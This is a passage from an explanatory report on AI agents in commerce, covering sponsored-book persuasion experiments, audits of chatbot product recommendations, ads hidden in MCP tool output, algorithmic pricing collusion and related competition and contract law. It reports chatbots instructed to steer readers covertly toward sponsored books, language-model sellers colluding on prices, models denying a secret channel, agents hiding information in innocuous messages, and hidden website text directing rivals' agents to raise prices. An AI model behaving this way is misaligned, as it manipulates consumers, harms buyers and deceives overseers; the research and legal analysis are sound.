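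Players can also earn equal totals while behaving differently. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compares people and language models that played the same trading game, though not against each other. The people made concessions to be fair, whereas the language models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers.

Fu and colleagues mention Walmart as one of the firms that already let software negotiate with suppliers, and *Brave new procurement deals* (Herold, Heller and colleagues, 2025) describes how firms use such chatbots for purchases that are not critical to the business. An outsider would need the terms of the deals and a comparable group of suppliers who had negotiated with a person to judge whether suppliers gain or lose. *AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a field experiment registered in February 2026, has a suitable design for consumer sales.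 The plan is for participants to bargain with real sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace, with different amounts of help from AI. The registration gives no results.

### Chatbots that promote books

Wu and colleagues showed, using simulated customers, that many models will recommend a sponsor's product when an operator asks them to. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how real people respond. In January and February 2026 they ran two experiments with a total of 2,012 regular eBook readers in the United States. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis methods for both, which left less room to pick out favourable results later.

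Each participant chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495, priced between $2.99 and $10, and expected to receive it free. After everyone had chosen, the researchers found that they could not deliver the books and paid participants the retail price instead. A fifth of the books that participants saw were sponsored, chosen at random. One group used a search page, and everyone else talked to one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b or DeepSeek v3.2. The last column shows how accurately people identified the promoted books, with a score of zero for anyone who reported no bias.

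| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

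Someone who picked at random would choose a sponsored book 20% of the time. Placing sponsored books first had little effect on the search page and only slightly more in the chatbot. Instructing the chatbot to persuade people had a much larger effect, and the five models did not differ significantly in how well they did this.

The chatbots praised the sponsored books and wrote an average of 67 more words about them than about the others. They also warned readers about the other books or described them flatly. Readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the chatbots did this more often. This is only a correlation, because the chatbots chose their own tactics and may have adapted them to the reader. They rarely made plainly false claims, so a rule that banned only falsehoods would still allow most of the persuasion.

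The share of participants who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the labels and warning, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison is also uncertain because the two groups took part in separate experiments two weeks apart. With about 400 people in each group, the true reduction could be as large as 12 points, but even that would leave about half the participants choosing a sponsored book.

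Most people did not report the promotion. In the group with the openly persuasive chatbot, 22.3% said they had noticed any bias, and about 80% of the books they then named were sponsored. The figure for the labelled group was oddly low at 35.1%, since those participants had a warning and could read the labels. Some of them may have known which books were sponsored but not thought of this as bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people registered the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's advice. Either way, the figure depends on both what people saw and how they judged it, so it probably understates how many saw the promotion.

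### What the one-dollar question leaves out

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept the book, and the differences between groups were not significant. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had produced "genuine conviction". Li describes it more narrowly, as no significant decline in this one measure.

The narrower reading is safer because the question shows whether a book is worth more than $1 to the participant, but not whether she would have preferred the one she would have chosen without the persuasion. Suppose a reader values the sponsored book at $3 and would otherwise have found one worth $6 to her. She keeps the book in both cases, so her loss of $3 doesn't appear in the results. The results also miss any loss to a reader who would take the dollar in both cases, and about two thirds of participants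 took it. The books cost $7.40 on average, so most people valued their chosen book at far less than its price.

The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and let everyone decide again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, including the one with labels, compared with 1.2 points in the search group. Only about a third had initially kept the book, so a 5-point drop equals roughly one in seven of them. Some may have reconsidered the book, while others may have resented the manipulation. Offering each participant a swap for an unsponsored book from the same search would have measured regret more directly.

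The losses in this experiment may well have been small. The chatbot's search tool returned the five books that best matched each request, and the sponsored book was picked at random from those five, so on average it was as suitable as the others. In Wu and colleagues' tests, by contrast, the sponsored flights cost about twice as much as the alternatives. Salvi and colleagues did not test whether people would follow the same persuasion when doing so cost them money.

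## What has been observed in deployed systems

In all these experiments, researchers wrote the agents' instructions and could read everything the agents did. OpenAI and Google don't fully document how their live products produce answers, so outsiders have to study them by asking questions as customers would and recording the replies.

### What chatbots recommend

In September 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (*If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, 2026) tested chatbots and search with 117 short product questions that real people had typed to chatbots. They sent each question three times to each of the ChatGPT and Gemini websites, the OpenAI and Google APIs (which let a developer's program send text to a model and receive the reply), and Google Search, which adds a generated summary called an AI Overview to many result pages. They got 1,536 answers to 1,755 requests, and nearly all the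 missing answers were from searches without a usable AI Overview.

The table covers only what consumers see and excludes the APIs. The first three rows count the 700 answers that recommended a product or brand. GPT-5.6 Luna labelled these answers, and its labels for first-person preferences agreed fairly well with those of three human checkers.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
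| States a preference in the first person | 79% | 7% | 2% |
| Calls a product the best | 73% | 43% | 48% |
| Asks the user a question | 82% | 94% | 97% |
| Overlap in products when the question is repeated | 18% | 29% | 42% |
| Overlap in cited websites when the question is repeated | 26% | 30% | 46% |

ChatGPT typically writes "my pick right now is", while Gemini offers a list. This difference in presentation is not evidence that either system's recommendations are better. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues did not measure whether people follow a "pick" more readily than a list. The persuasive chatbots in Salvi and colleagues' study did change what people chose, but they used several tactics at once.

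Overlap is the number of products that both answers name, divided by the number that either names. Two lists of five products overlap by 11% if they share one product, 25% if they share two and 43% if they share three. ChatGPT's answers to a repeated question differed from each other about as much as they differed from Google's AI Overviews. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the count treats "Apple iPhone 14" and "iPhone 14" as different products.

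A manufacturer who asks ChatGPT once and doesn't find her espresso machine in the answer has learned very little, and so has an auditor who finds a sponsor's product there. If a payment raised a product's share of recommendations from 20% to 30%, the auditor would need roughly 300 answers from before the payment and 300 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

### Why the API gives a different picture

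Most researchers who study product recommendations use APIs, which let them choose the model and repeat a request thousands of times. On a model provider's website, the provider chooses the model and adds search and other components. To compare the two, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent each question to the API a fraction of a second after the website had answered it.

On average, only 12.0% of the cited websites matched between the API and the web version for ChatGPT, and 14.8% for Gemini. Some of this mismatch is ordinary variation, since even two visits to ChatGPT's web version had only 26% of their sources in common (last row of the table), but switching to the API cut that overlap by about half. ChatGPT's API also cited manufacturers such as Nvidia and Asus more often, while the web version cited more technology magazines. Someone who audited only the API would therefore overestimate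 how often ChatGPT sends consumers to a manufacturer's own claims.

The comparison covers sources, not the recommended products. It also can't separate the effect of the API from that of the model, because the logged-out ChatGPT website doesn't show which model is answering. Still, it suggests that results such as Wu and colleagues' may not describe the deployed system.

Citations are an incomplete record of the pages a search returns. ChatGPT's API returned about 37 pages per search and cited about three of them. These counts don't establish which pages influenced the answer.

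### Whether payment changes the answer

The audit didn't test whether advertisers influence ChatGPT's recommendations. In another study, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, Lurie and colleagues used 91 simulated accounts to record the ads ChatGPT showed. They found that lower-income users were more likely to see ads, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. Ads appeared most often with requests for product recommendations, in 10–14% of sessions. They appeared below the answer, separate from its text, as OpenAI describes.

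*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes how OpenAI fills its separate ad slot through an auction that weighs each bid by the ad's relevance to the conversation. Google's ads can also appear inside an AI Overview. A separate slot makes it easier for users to recognise paid content, but they can't tell from it whether OpenAI keeps its promise that the answers stay independent of the ads.

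OpenAI introduces ads country by country, so an auditor could test whether they change ChatGPT's recommendations. The auditor could ask the same questions before and after the launch in one country, and on the same days in a country without ads. If recommendations shifted towards advertisers only in the first country, a general update to the model would be an unlikely explanation. The European Commission's decision of 31 August 2026 to regulate ChatGPT as a very large search engine should help, since it brings independent audits and access to data for researchers.

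### Advertising that agents read first

Agents also receive advertising through the tools they use. Many connect to shops and databases through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside tools. A program called an MCP server runs the tool and returns text. The model reads this text before the user sees anything, so a "Sponsored" label in it may never reach the user.

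Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, measured how common such ads were in November 2026. They collected server addresses from directories, software registries, public logs of security certificates, and settings files that developers had posted on GitHub. They also identified 173 advertising networks that cater to agents and chatbots, and followed those networks' traces. Of the 332,130 addresses they contacted, 101,363 answered and listed what they offered. They then sent test questions to tools that only read data, and got usable results from 79,892 servers.

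There was evidence of advertising on 579 servers, or 0.57% of those that answered. On 495 of these, the server's description of itself or its tools contained or mentioned paid content, and 226 returned ads in response to the test questions, with some doing both. Of 122,656 software packages that users can run on their own computers, 52 served ads.

These figures count servers without accounting for how much each one is used. A shopping server with a million users counts the same as an abandoned hobby project, so an agent that shops may encounter ads far more than 0.57% of the time. Another 159,724 addresses required a login, so Pouryousef and colleagues could not see what they serve.

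Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads carried an explicit sponsored label, and 30.0% named the advertiser. The researchers looked for five kinds of disclosure based on EU and US rules, including the reason for showing the ad and its separation from unpaid results. They found none of these in 42.2% of the ads.

An ad can be unlabelled without biasing the recommendation. Most of the ads that Pouryousef and colleagues could trace to a server's operator were affiliate links, which earn the operator a commission when someone buys. The operator may have added its link to a product that would have been in the results anyway. Only 197 ads, on nine servers, were items that the operator had inserted as sponsored content, which can change what the agent sees first. For 64.9% of all the ad links, however, an agent couldn't tell the destination from the link itself.

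The ads varied with what the user seemed to want. When the researchers repeated a question, they got almost the same ads. When they kept the topic but changed the intent, usually by asking where to buy something online, the overlap fell by about 40 percentage points. The labelling did not change. Operators also have a reason to omit labels, because agents in Allouah and colleagues' mock shop were less likely to choose a product tagged "Sponsored".

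### Petrol stations with pricing software

The evidence on prices from real markets concerns older software. The software's effect is hard to isolate, mainly because sellers choose whether to buy it. A well-run petrol station, for example, may install pricing software and also earn more for unrelated reasons.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, which must report every price change to a public authority. Nobody had recorded which stations used pricing software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in four behaviours: how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to oil prices and to local weather (Clark and Ershov, 2023). They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed most sharply within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations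 met this test, most of them in summer 2017, when such software became widely available in Germany.

Well-run stations may be more likely to adopt the software and may also earn higher margins without it. To account for this, the study predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted the software. A head office may subsidise the software across the brand, and that decision depends little on any one manager's skill. By this method, adoption raised margins by about 15%. The estimate would be wrong if head offices had changed their pricing policy in other ways at the same time.

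Stations with no local rival didn't earn higher margins after adopting the software. They should have if it raised margins by predicting demand better, since that benefit doesn't depend on competition. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none had.

An earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), used three habits instead of four, counted about 30% of stations as adopters and estimated an average increase of 9%. The average therefore depends a good deal on which stations count as adopters. The increase for pairs of stations that had both adopted was already 38% in that draft.

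The draft also reports that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, perhaps because the programs needed time to learn. After adoption, stations were more likely to cut prices immediately when a rival did, but no more likely to follow a rival's increase. This looks like tacit collusion, although the researchers know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any brand or software company.

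### Price cuts and resets on Amazon

Repricing software can also lower prices. In Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, a study of sellers on Amazon, firms that started using the software cut their prices by 16.9%, and market prices fell by 9.7%. Musolff used an event study, which lines up sellers by when each adopted the software and compares prices before and after. A slow trend in costs can't easily explain a sudden drop at that moment. But sellers choose when to adopt the software, and one who adopts it because a rival has just arrived might have cut prices anyway.

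The software suppliers then found a way out of the price war. Suppose two sellers of Maria's espresso machine keep undercutting each other by one cent until both are near $320. One seller's program then raises its price to $400. The other seller's rule sets its price at $399.99, and prices slowly fall again. Musolff found that when a seller adopted such a "resetting" strategy against fewer than about five serious rivals, market prices eventually rose by 11.4%. Such cycles were still fairly rare in the data.

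*Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) reports that heavier use of algorithms was correlated with relatively lower prices where searching took customers a lot of effort. This is another reason not to assume that software always hurts shoppers, although a correlation is weaker evidence than a change at a known date.

### When one seller is faster

In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) explain how software can raise prices without collusion. They tracked allergy medicines at five large online retailers. Two retailers could change prices within the hour, one changed them daily, and two only early on Sunday mornings. For the same products, the daily retailer charged 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers about 30% more.

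Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms* gives an example of how fast pricing software can raise prices. A shop programs its software to stay $3 below a rival in a market where the competitive price would be $15. If the rival cuts its price to $14, the shop immediately drops to $11, and the rival gains hardly any customers. The rival may do better by charging more to the customers who stay, which lets the shop charge more too.

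The price gaps alone don't prove this, since the slow retailers may have had higher costs or more loyal customers. Brown and MacKay have better evidence from timing, because the fast retailers reacted soon after the slower ones changed their prices. To estimate the effect on price levels, they fitted a model of demand to the data and calculated what would happen if all five retailers set prices simultaneously. In the 2021 version of the paper, they estimated that the unequal speeds raised average prices by 5%, but this figure depends on the model being right.

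Brown and MacKay also suggest another reading of the German results. If both stations have committed to fast pricing rules, margins could rise without either program learning to collude.

None of these studies involved language models. The petrol data end in 2018, and the papers by Musolff and by Brown and MacKay were circulating by 2022, before Fish and colleagues first let GPT-4 set prices in a laboratory. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* is more recent, but it models Q-learners. The American lawsuits over rent-setting software that Clark and Ershov mention date from 2022 and 2023 and also concern older programs. The German result resembles the laboratory finding that prices rise most when both agents can see each other's prices, but a language model may respond to a rival quite differently from a petrol station's software.

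### Collusion between live agents

Lee's October 2026 review of the research contains no case of language model agents colluding in a live market. All the market data he cites come from older software, and all the evidence on language models comes from experiments. A single review can miss a case, and an outsider would find such collusion hard to recognise.

Suppose two shops use language models to price the espresso machine, and both keep the price at $400. Equal prices alone don't prove collusion. The agents' plans and price histories would help show whether they colluded, but those records belong to the shops or their software suppliers, who have no reason to publish them. If the agents exchanged messages, nobody may have kept a copy, and tacit collusion involves no messages. Asking the agents can't replace these records, because some of Zeng and Rudzicz's models often denied having accepted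 a secret channel.

Outsiders also don't know which sellers have adopted language models. Researchers could infer which German petrol stations had adopted new pricing software because they had data on every price change and the software altered the stations' pricing patterns. A shop that replaces an old repricing program with a language model may keep changing its prices just as often, so the same method might miss the switch. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of the pricing software used at petrol stations. A similar census of language models would at least show which sellers to examine.

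With such a census, researchers could study how prices change around outages and model updates. These affect many of a provider's customers on the same day, and no shop chooses the date. If rival shops that shared a model cut their prices every time it was replaced, and other shops didn't, the old model had probably been keeping those prices up. An outage would be less informative, because a shop whose agent is offline may keep its last price.

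## How competition law applies

Suppose two shops both keep the price of Maria's espresso machine at $400. If they agreed on that price, they have formed a cartel, which is punishable by heavy fines under American and European law, and also by prison under American law. If each shop simply watched the other's price and saw no reason to go lower, they have usually done nothing illegal, even though Maria pays the same amount.

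### Why the law looks for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890), the main American law against cartels, prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. A seller can't do any of these alone. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), a case about hotel prices, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit explains that claimants must show something like a "meeting of minds". Circumstantial evidence can be enough, without a written contract or a confession, because outsiders can seldom get direct evidence of a cartel.

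European Union law prohibits agreements between competitors and also "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly coordinate without agreeing on anything definite. Two shops that tell each other next month's prices can break this rule even if neither promises to stick to them. The rule doesn't cover firms that merely behave alike, and the lawyers Prompers, Ford and colleagues note in *Agentic AI* (April 2026) that tacit collusion is not in itself unlawful. British law makes the same distinction.

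Competition law generally allows firms to match each other's prices if they have no agreement to do so. One reason is that a judge who wanted to stop two petrol stations from matching prices would have to tell the owners what to charge instead. The other is that equal prices alone don't show whether the owners have an understanding.

American courts require "plus factors" in addition to similar prices. The Third Circuit lists three: evidence that a firm had a motive to fix prices, evidence that it acted against its own interests, and signs of a traditional conspiracy. An example of the second is a shop that refuses to cut its price when a cut would clearly be profitable, which is odd unless the shop knows that its rivals will hold back too.

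The legal test also depends on the type of agreement. An agreement between competitors to fix prices is illegal "per se", which means the court won't consider arguments about its benefits. For most other agreements, such as a contract between a shop and its software supplier, the court weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

### A firm that tells its agent to collude

Suppose the owners of the two shops agree to charge $400, and each then tells her pricing agent to hold that price and report any cut. Both firms are liable, and in many countries the owners are personally liable too. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, in *AI and collusion* (2026), calls this conduct "unambiguously illegal". Its example is a 2016 case in which it found that two online poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and had used pricing software to carry out the agreement.

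A prosecutor would have to prove the agreement between the owners, and the agents' instructions could be evidence of it. In *Old Crime, New Code*, a speech given in May 2026, the US Justice Department's head of criminal antitrust enforcement, Daniel Glad, pointed out that every query to a language model that helps with pricing leaves a log. He also warned that a lawyer's approval is no defence, because the government need only prove that the conduct was intentional.

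If an owner tells her agent to seek a collusive deal but no rival accepts, there is no agreement for Section 1 to prohibit, although other laws may apply.

### Rivals that use one vendor's tool

Competitors that never speak to each other may all buy pricing advice from the same software company. Lawyers compare this arrangement to a wheel, with the software company as the hub and its contract with each customer as a spoke. The spokes are usually lawful. To prove price-fixing, a claimant must also show a rim, meaning an agreement among the customers themselves.

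The best-known example is RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to American landlords. The Justice Department sued it in August 2024 and added six property managers as defendants in January 2025. According to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of RealPage's products used confidential data from competing landlords, including new leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. The software also had "guardrails", rules that could override its normal calculation and tended to raise rents. Landlords who used it discussed pricing strategies at meetings that RealPage ran.

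The department alleged two kinds of agreement, one to share confidential data for use in pricing and one to use the software in a way that aligned rents. It didn't need to show that landlords had agreed on any particular rent. In a second *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), the department alleges that the landlord Willow Bridge sent data to RealPage every day, received recommendations based on its rivals' data, and understood that using the software would probably align its prices with theirs.

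RealPage settled without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing, as Fortune (2025) reported, and a judge approved the settlement in May 2026, according to Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. Its main terms separate two uses of data:

- When the software calculates a rent, it may generally use only the landlord's own data and public information.
- When RealPage trains its models, it may use other landlords' data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from a lease still in force.

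RealPage must also let landlords reject its recommendations, and any limit on how far a rent can rise in one step must apply equally to cuts. A monitor will check compliance for three years.

These terms cover the exchange of information but not tacit collusion. Software that reads every advertised rent in a city and never undercuts competing landlords would comply with the rules on data. The pricing agents in Fish and colleagues' experiments would also comply, since they used only their own results and their rival's posted prices.

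### Where the rent cases stand

The Justice Department has since settled with most of the landlords it sued. The latest settlement described in *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (Legal 500, 2026) is a proposed decree of 4 September with the property manager Pinnacle. Several states are still suing RealPage, which argues that the federal settlement leaves nothing to decide in their case. The states disagreed in a September filing (Monterose, 2026, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). Greystar agreed to pay nine states $7 million, as Courthouse News reported, or about $8.50 for each of the more than 820,000 rental units it manages nationwide.

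Tenants obtained more through their own class action. On 15 October 2026 a federal judge in Tennessee approved settlements worth $359,925,000 for people who had rented homes priced with RealPage's software between October 2018 and November 2025. Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell* reports that 41 property companies settled and that the case against RealPage continues. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) presents the settlements as the end of the case, but the order it quotes dismisses the claims only against the "Settling Defendants". The companies deny wrongdoing, and because they settled, no court had to decide whether they broke the law.

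### Two appeals courts and one software vendor

Two cases about Cendyn's software, which recommends room rates to casino hotels, have tested how much a claimant must allege to reach trial. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of *Gibson v. Cendyn Group*, about hotels in Las Vegas. In July 2026 the Third Circuit revived the *Cornish-Adebiyi* case, about hotels in Atlantic City. The Third Circuit was the first federal appeals court to let a claim of algorithmic price-fixing go forward, according to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026).

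In the Atlantic City case, hotel guests allege that the casinos sent Cendyn current, confidential prices and occupancy figures, knowing that their competitors did the same. They also allege that Cendyn's clients charged the recommended rate 90% of the time. Casinos had long kept rooms cheap to attract gamblers, so higher room rates could suggest that each casino expected the others to raise theirs. The Third Circuit held that these claims, which the guests still have to prove, could support a finding of conspiracy if true.

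Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels* that the decision may conflict with the Las Vegas ruling and lead to a Supreme Court case. But the two complaints made different allegations. Holland & Knight (2026) see a common test emerging in the lower courts, which let a claim proceed if competitors pooled confidential data in the software and dismiss it otherwise. The Third Circuit also put much weight on the data. It saw independent reasons to buy dynamic pricing software, but "rarely legitimate business justifications" for giving competitors such information (quoted in MLex's *Atlantic City hotel operators must face US antitrust case, appeals court rules*, 2026).

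Glad applied the same reasoning to language models. He imagined two competitors that give one model their confidential prices and capacity and then follow its recommendations. If each understood that its data would shape the other's prices, the model could be the hub of a cartel. He added that most AI providers train their models on users' inputs by default, so the data might also reach a rival through training. This second route seems less likely. Providers commonly exclude business customers' data from training unless the customer agrees, and a single shop's price list would have to influence the trained model enough to affect a rival's prices.

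Competitors' use of the same model is a much weaker basis for a claim than their pooling of data in it. The four Claude sellers in Lee's study shared a model and charged close to the monopoly price, but they exchanged no confidential information. The software company can also be liable. The Competition and Markets Authority warns pricing consultants that they may break the law if they use confidential information from each of several rivals to advise them. The provider of a general model does nothing comparable if two customers merely ask the model for pricing advice separately.

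### State and city laws on pricing software

San Francisco and Seattle have banned rent-setting software that uses competitors' non-public data, without waiting for the courts to act. New York State passed a similar law, which faced a legal challenge in early 2026. In an interview at that time, Arman Oruc, a partner at the law firm Goodwin, said he expected more such laws in politically sensitive industries. He considered outright bans bad policy because the software also makes markets more efficient.

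California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since 1 January 2026, covers every industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as a method that two or more people use and that relies on competitor data to influence prices. The data need not be confidential, so the definition is wide enough to include a language model that reads rivals' websites. The law prohibits using such a method as part of an anticompetitive agreement, or forcing someone else to adopt its recommended price. It also helps claimants get past the first stage of a lawsuit. Where no one uses force, a violation still requires an agreement, so two Californian shops whose agents independently settled on $400 could still argue in their defence that they had not agreed on the price.

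### Agents that agree by message

Now suppose that the two owners never speak and tell their agents only to maximise profit. The agents exchange messages and agree on $400, much as Anthropic's sellers agreed on price floors by the third round. The agents have clearly made an agreement in the ordinary sense, but the legal difficulty is whether it can be attributed to the shops.

The European Commission's guidelines, which Prompers and colleagues quote, treat an algorithm like an employee or consultant working under a firm's "direction or control", so the firm is liable even if the algorithm informed its actions. On this view, a claimant would have to prove what the agents agreed and that each was acting for its firm. The owners' ignorance of the agreement would be a poor defence, just as it would be if a sales manager had made it.

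Prompers and colleagues nevertheless expect authorities to ask whether the firm could reasonably have predicted or prevented the agent's behaviour. This protects a careful owner more than the comparison with an employee suggests. They also warn that many authorities, including the Commission, won't reduce a firm's fine for having a good compliance programme.

American law is less settled. Glad said that intent "travels with the human decision to contribute to and rely on the system", and that it depends on what people knew and what they did with that knowledge. This covers an owner who sends an agent to make a deal she couldn't lawfully make herself, and probably one who reads the agents' messages and lets the arrangement continue. An owner who never read the messages would be harder to prosecute criminally, because there may be no human decision to collude. Civil claimants could argue that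 a company is liable for its agent's acts, but courts haven't settled whether software can bind a company in this way.

The messages would be unusually good evidence if anyone kept them, but agents might also communicate in ways that a reader would miss. The Competition and Markets Authority mentions an experiment in which agents learned to hide confidential information in an innocent-looking message about the weather. Prompers and colleagues describe competitors that hide text on their websites telling each other's agents to raise prices by a set percentage on a set date. If the firms arranged this together, they have colluded. A supplier that hides text to make other companies' agents favour its products has acted alone, so European competition law would apply only if the supplier dominated its market.

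### Agents that match prices without a message

If the agents only watch each other's prices, normally no one is liable under American or European law. A claimant would need evidence of contact between the firms, such as shared data or a conversation about how their agents should respond to each other, because high prices alone show little more than that the market is profitable.

The plus factors could also mislead a court. Some of Lee's Gemini sellers kept their prices unprofitably high because they had stopped trying other prices. If human sellers had done the same, a lawyer would point to it as conduct against their own interests and a sign of conspiracy.

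In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority says it may also be able to deal with coordination through a market investigation, in which it examines a whole market and can order changes. It doesn't have to decide whether the firms reached an understanding, and it could require a shop to change its pricing agent even if the shop hadn't broken the law.

In its March 2026 statement, the authority calls the research "still emerging", notes that scholars have reached no consensus, and does not claim that such collusion is already common. It nevertheless advises firms to keep rivals' confidential information out of their pricing tools, take extreme care when discussing algorithms with competitors, test how different prompts affect prices, and consider telling agents explicitly not to collude. It now offers leniency to firms that report an exchange of sensitive information through a shared algorithm,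 and rewards of up to £250,000 to people who report a cartel.

These incentives work best when somebody knows of an agreement. Glad makes a similar argument for the American whistleblower programme, which paid its first reward, $1 million, in January 2026. Engineers and account managers may all know what a shared pricing tool does, so there are more potential witnesses than in a traditional cartel. But if two agents have arrived at a high price by themselves, an engineer may have nothing illegal to report.

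### Does existing law go far enough?

Glad argues that the rule against collusion doesn't change with the technology. Mondaq's *Collusion By Code*, a legal analysis of his speech, takes the department's view to be that existing law is sufficient. Economic Liberties, an American campaign group, welcomes the Third Circuit's decision on similar grounds in *Ruling on Atlantic City Casino Pricing Algorithm is a Warning Shot* (2026). The argument is persuasive for firms that pool confidential data or knowingly send agents to negotiate, because in both cases people have chosen to replace competition with something else. It doesn't resolve the problem of agents that match prices by themselves, because Glad relies on an agreement among competitors to distinguish a cartel from lawful conduct, and these agents may not have made one.

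Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, argue that this leaves a dangerous gap. They had two Gemini agents decide how much of two products to make. With a prompt about efficiency, each agent came to dominate one product after two rounds. With a prompt about beating the competitor, the agents had partly specialised after five rounds. The experiment is weak evidence of collusion, since it was informal, lasted only ten rounds, and didn't show that customers paid more. Specialising can also reduce costs. But Fish and colleagues, in larger and better-controlled experiments, also found that innocent-looking changes to a prompt affected prices.

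Jain and Kiran want firms to disclose the prompts of their pricing agents and test them in simulated markets before using them. Testing seems more useful than disclosure, because a prompt's effect on prices is hard to predict from its wording. Jain and Kiran also want regulators to explain when similar prompts create a legal risk, and to protect firms that decide independently.

Others worry about firms that did not mean to do anything wrong. A columnist in Mint thinks that legal doctrine on autonomous agents may already reach too far. Oruc points out that the defendants in the cases he has seen are not accused of telephoning each other, and that competitors may choose the same software because it is good. His objection is a good one against any rule that treats a shared vendor as proof of a cartel. It is less convincing when customers know that the vendor uses their rivals' confidential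 data, because they could choose a product that doesn't.

The objection is stronger when agents make an agreement that their owners neither wanted nor knew about. In the United States, successful private claimants can recover three times their loss, so a small shop could face a large bill because of a few messages it never saw. But the shop chose to let the agent negotiate and kept the extra profit, and if it were never liable, it would have a reason not to check what the agent was doing. A foreseeability test might be a fair compromise, although the published experiments have made high prices easier to foresee. If the same test applied to agents that only watch prices, almost any firm with a language model pricing agent could be at risk of liability.

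### Who would pay under a rule about conduct

Lawmakers could close the gap by dropping the agreement requirement and penalising conduct that keeps prices high. But choosing the right firm to penalise would be difficult, because in Lee's experiment the sellers that led prices up were not the ones that earned the most.

In the market that combined Gemini and DeepSeek, for example, the collusion index was about 0.87 for the DeepSeek sellers and 0.59 for the Gemini sellers, which held prices up. A regulator that penalised the price leader would therefore fine the firms that gained less and leave the larger gains unpunished.

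If the regulator instead took a fixed share of each seller's profit above the competitive level, a DeepSeek seller would pay about one and a half times as much as a Gemini seller, although it had charged customers less. This would discourage firms from undercutting a high price, even though customers need them to do so.

A ban on punishing price cuts would work no better. Once prices had settled, the Gemini sellers seldom responded to being undercut, so an investigator would find little to call punishment. A strict ban might even stop sellers from matching a rival's lower price, which is ordinary competition.

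The regulator could avoid choosing between leaders and followers by penalising every seller whose price was above the competitive level. Lee could calculate that level from a formula, but a regulator would have to estimate it from each seller's costs and customers, and an honest seller couldn't be sure in advance which price was legal.

These were simulated markets with cheap models. In real markets the leader might also earn the most, so a rule would have to work whether or not it does. An order that changes how agents price throughout a market, like those available after a British market investigation, doesn't depend on identifying who was responsible. But the shops would keep what they had already earned, and Maria would get none of her money back.

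## What an agent's provider owes the person it acts for

Competition law deals with markets, so Maria has to turn to contract and consumer law for a single bad purchase. Anthropic's report on Project Deal concludes that the legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet". *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment*, which quotes this conclusion, raises the question of who is responsible when an agent exceeds its mandate or makes a deal that causes a loss.

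Suppose Maria tells her agent to buy an espresso machine with a built-in grinder for at most $400. The shop's agent falsely writes that a certain machine has a grinder, and Maria's agent buys it for $430. The company that provides her agent collects a $28 commission from the manufacturer. When the machine arrives, Maria finds out about the price and the missing grinder, but not about the commission.

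### Does the purchase bind her?

In almost all of the United States, language model agents can probably form a contract without a person reviewing it. *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, from Proskauer, reports that every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. In Maine's version, *§9414. Automated transaction* lets two electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions".

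The drafters regarded software as a tool, and the person who uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. They thought the intention that a contract requires comes from programming and using the software. They had in mind systems such as a computer that reorders stock when supplies run low. But they foresaw that programs might learn and act autonomously, and expected courts to adapt the definition if that happened.

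If Maria had sent a human assistant with her credit card, a purchase over the $400 limit would usually still bind her unless the shop knew or should have known about the limit, because a shop may rely on the authority she appears to have given him. A court that treats her AI agent as a tool would reach the same result more directly, since it would not need to consider whether the agent had exceeded its authority.

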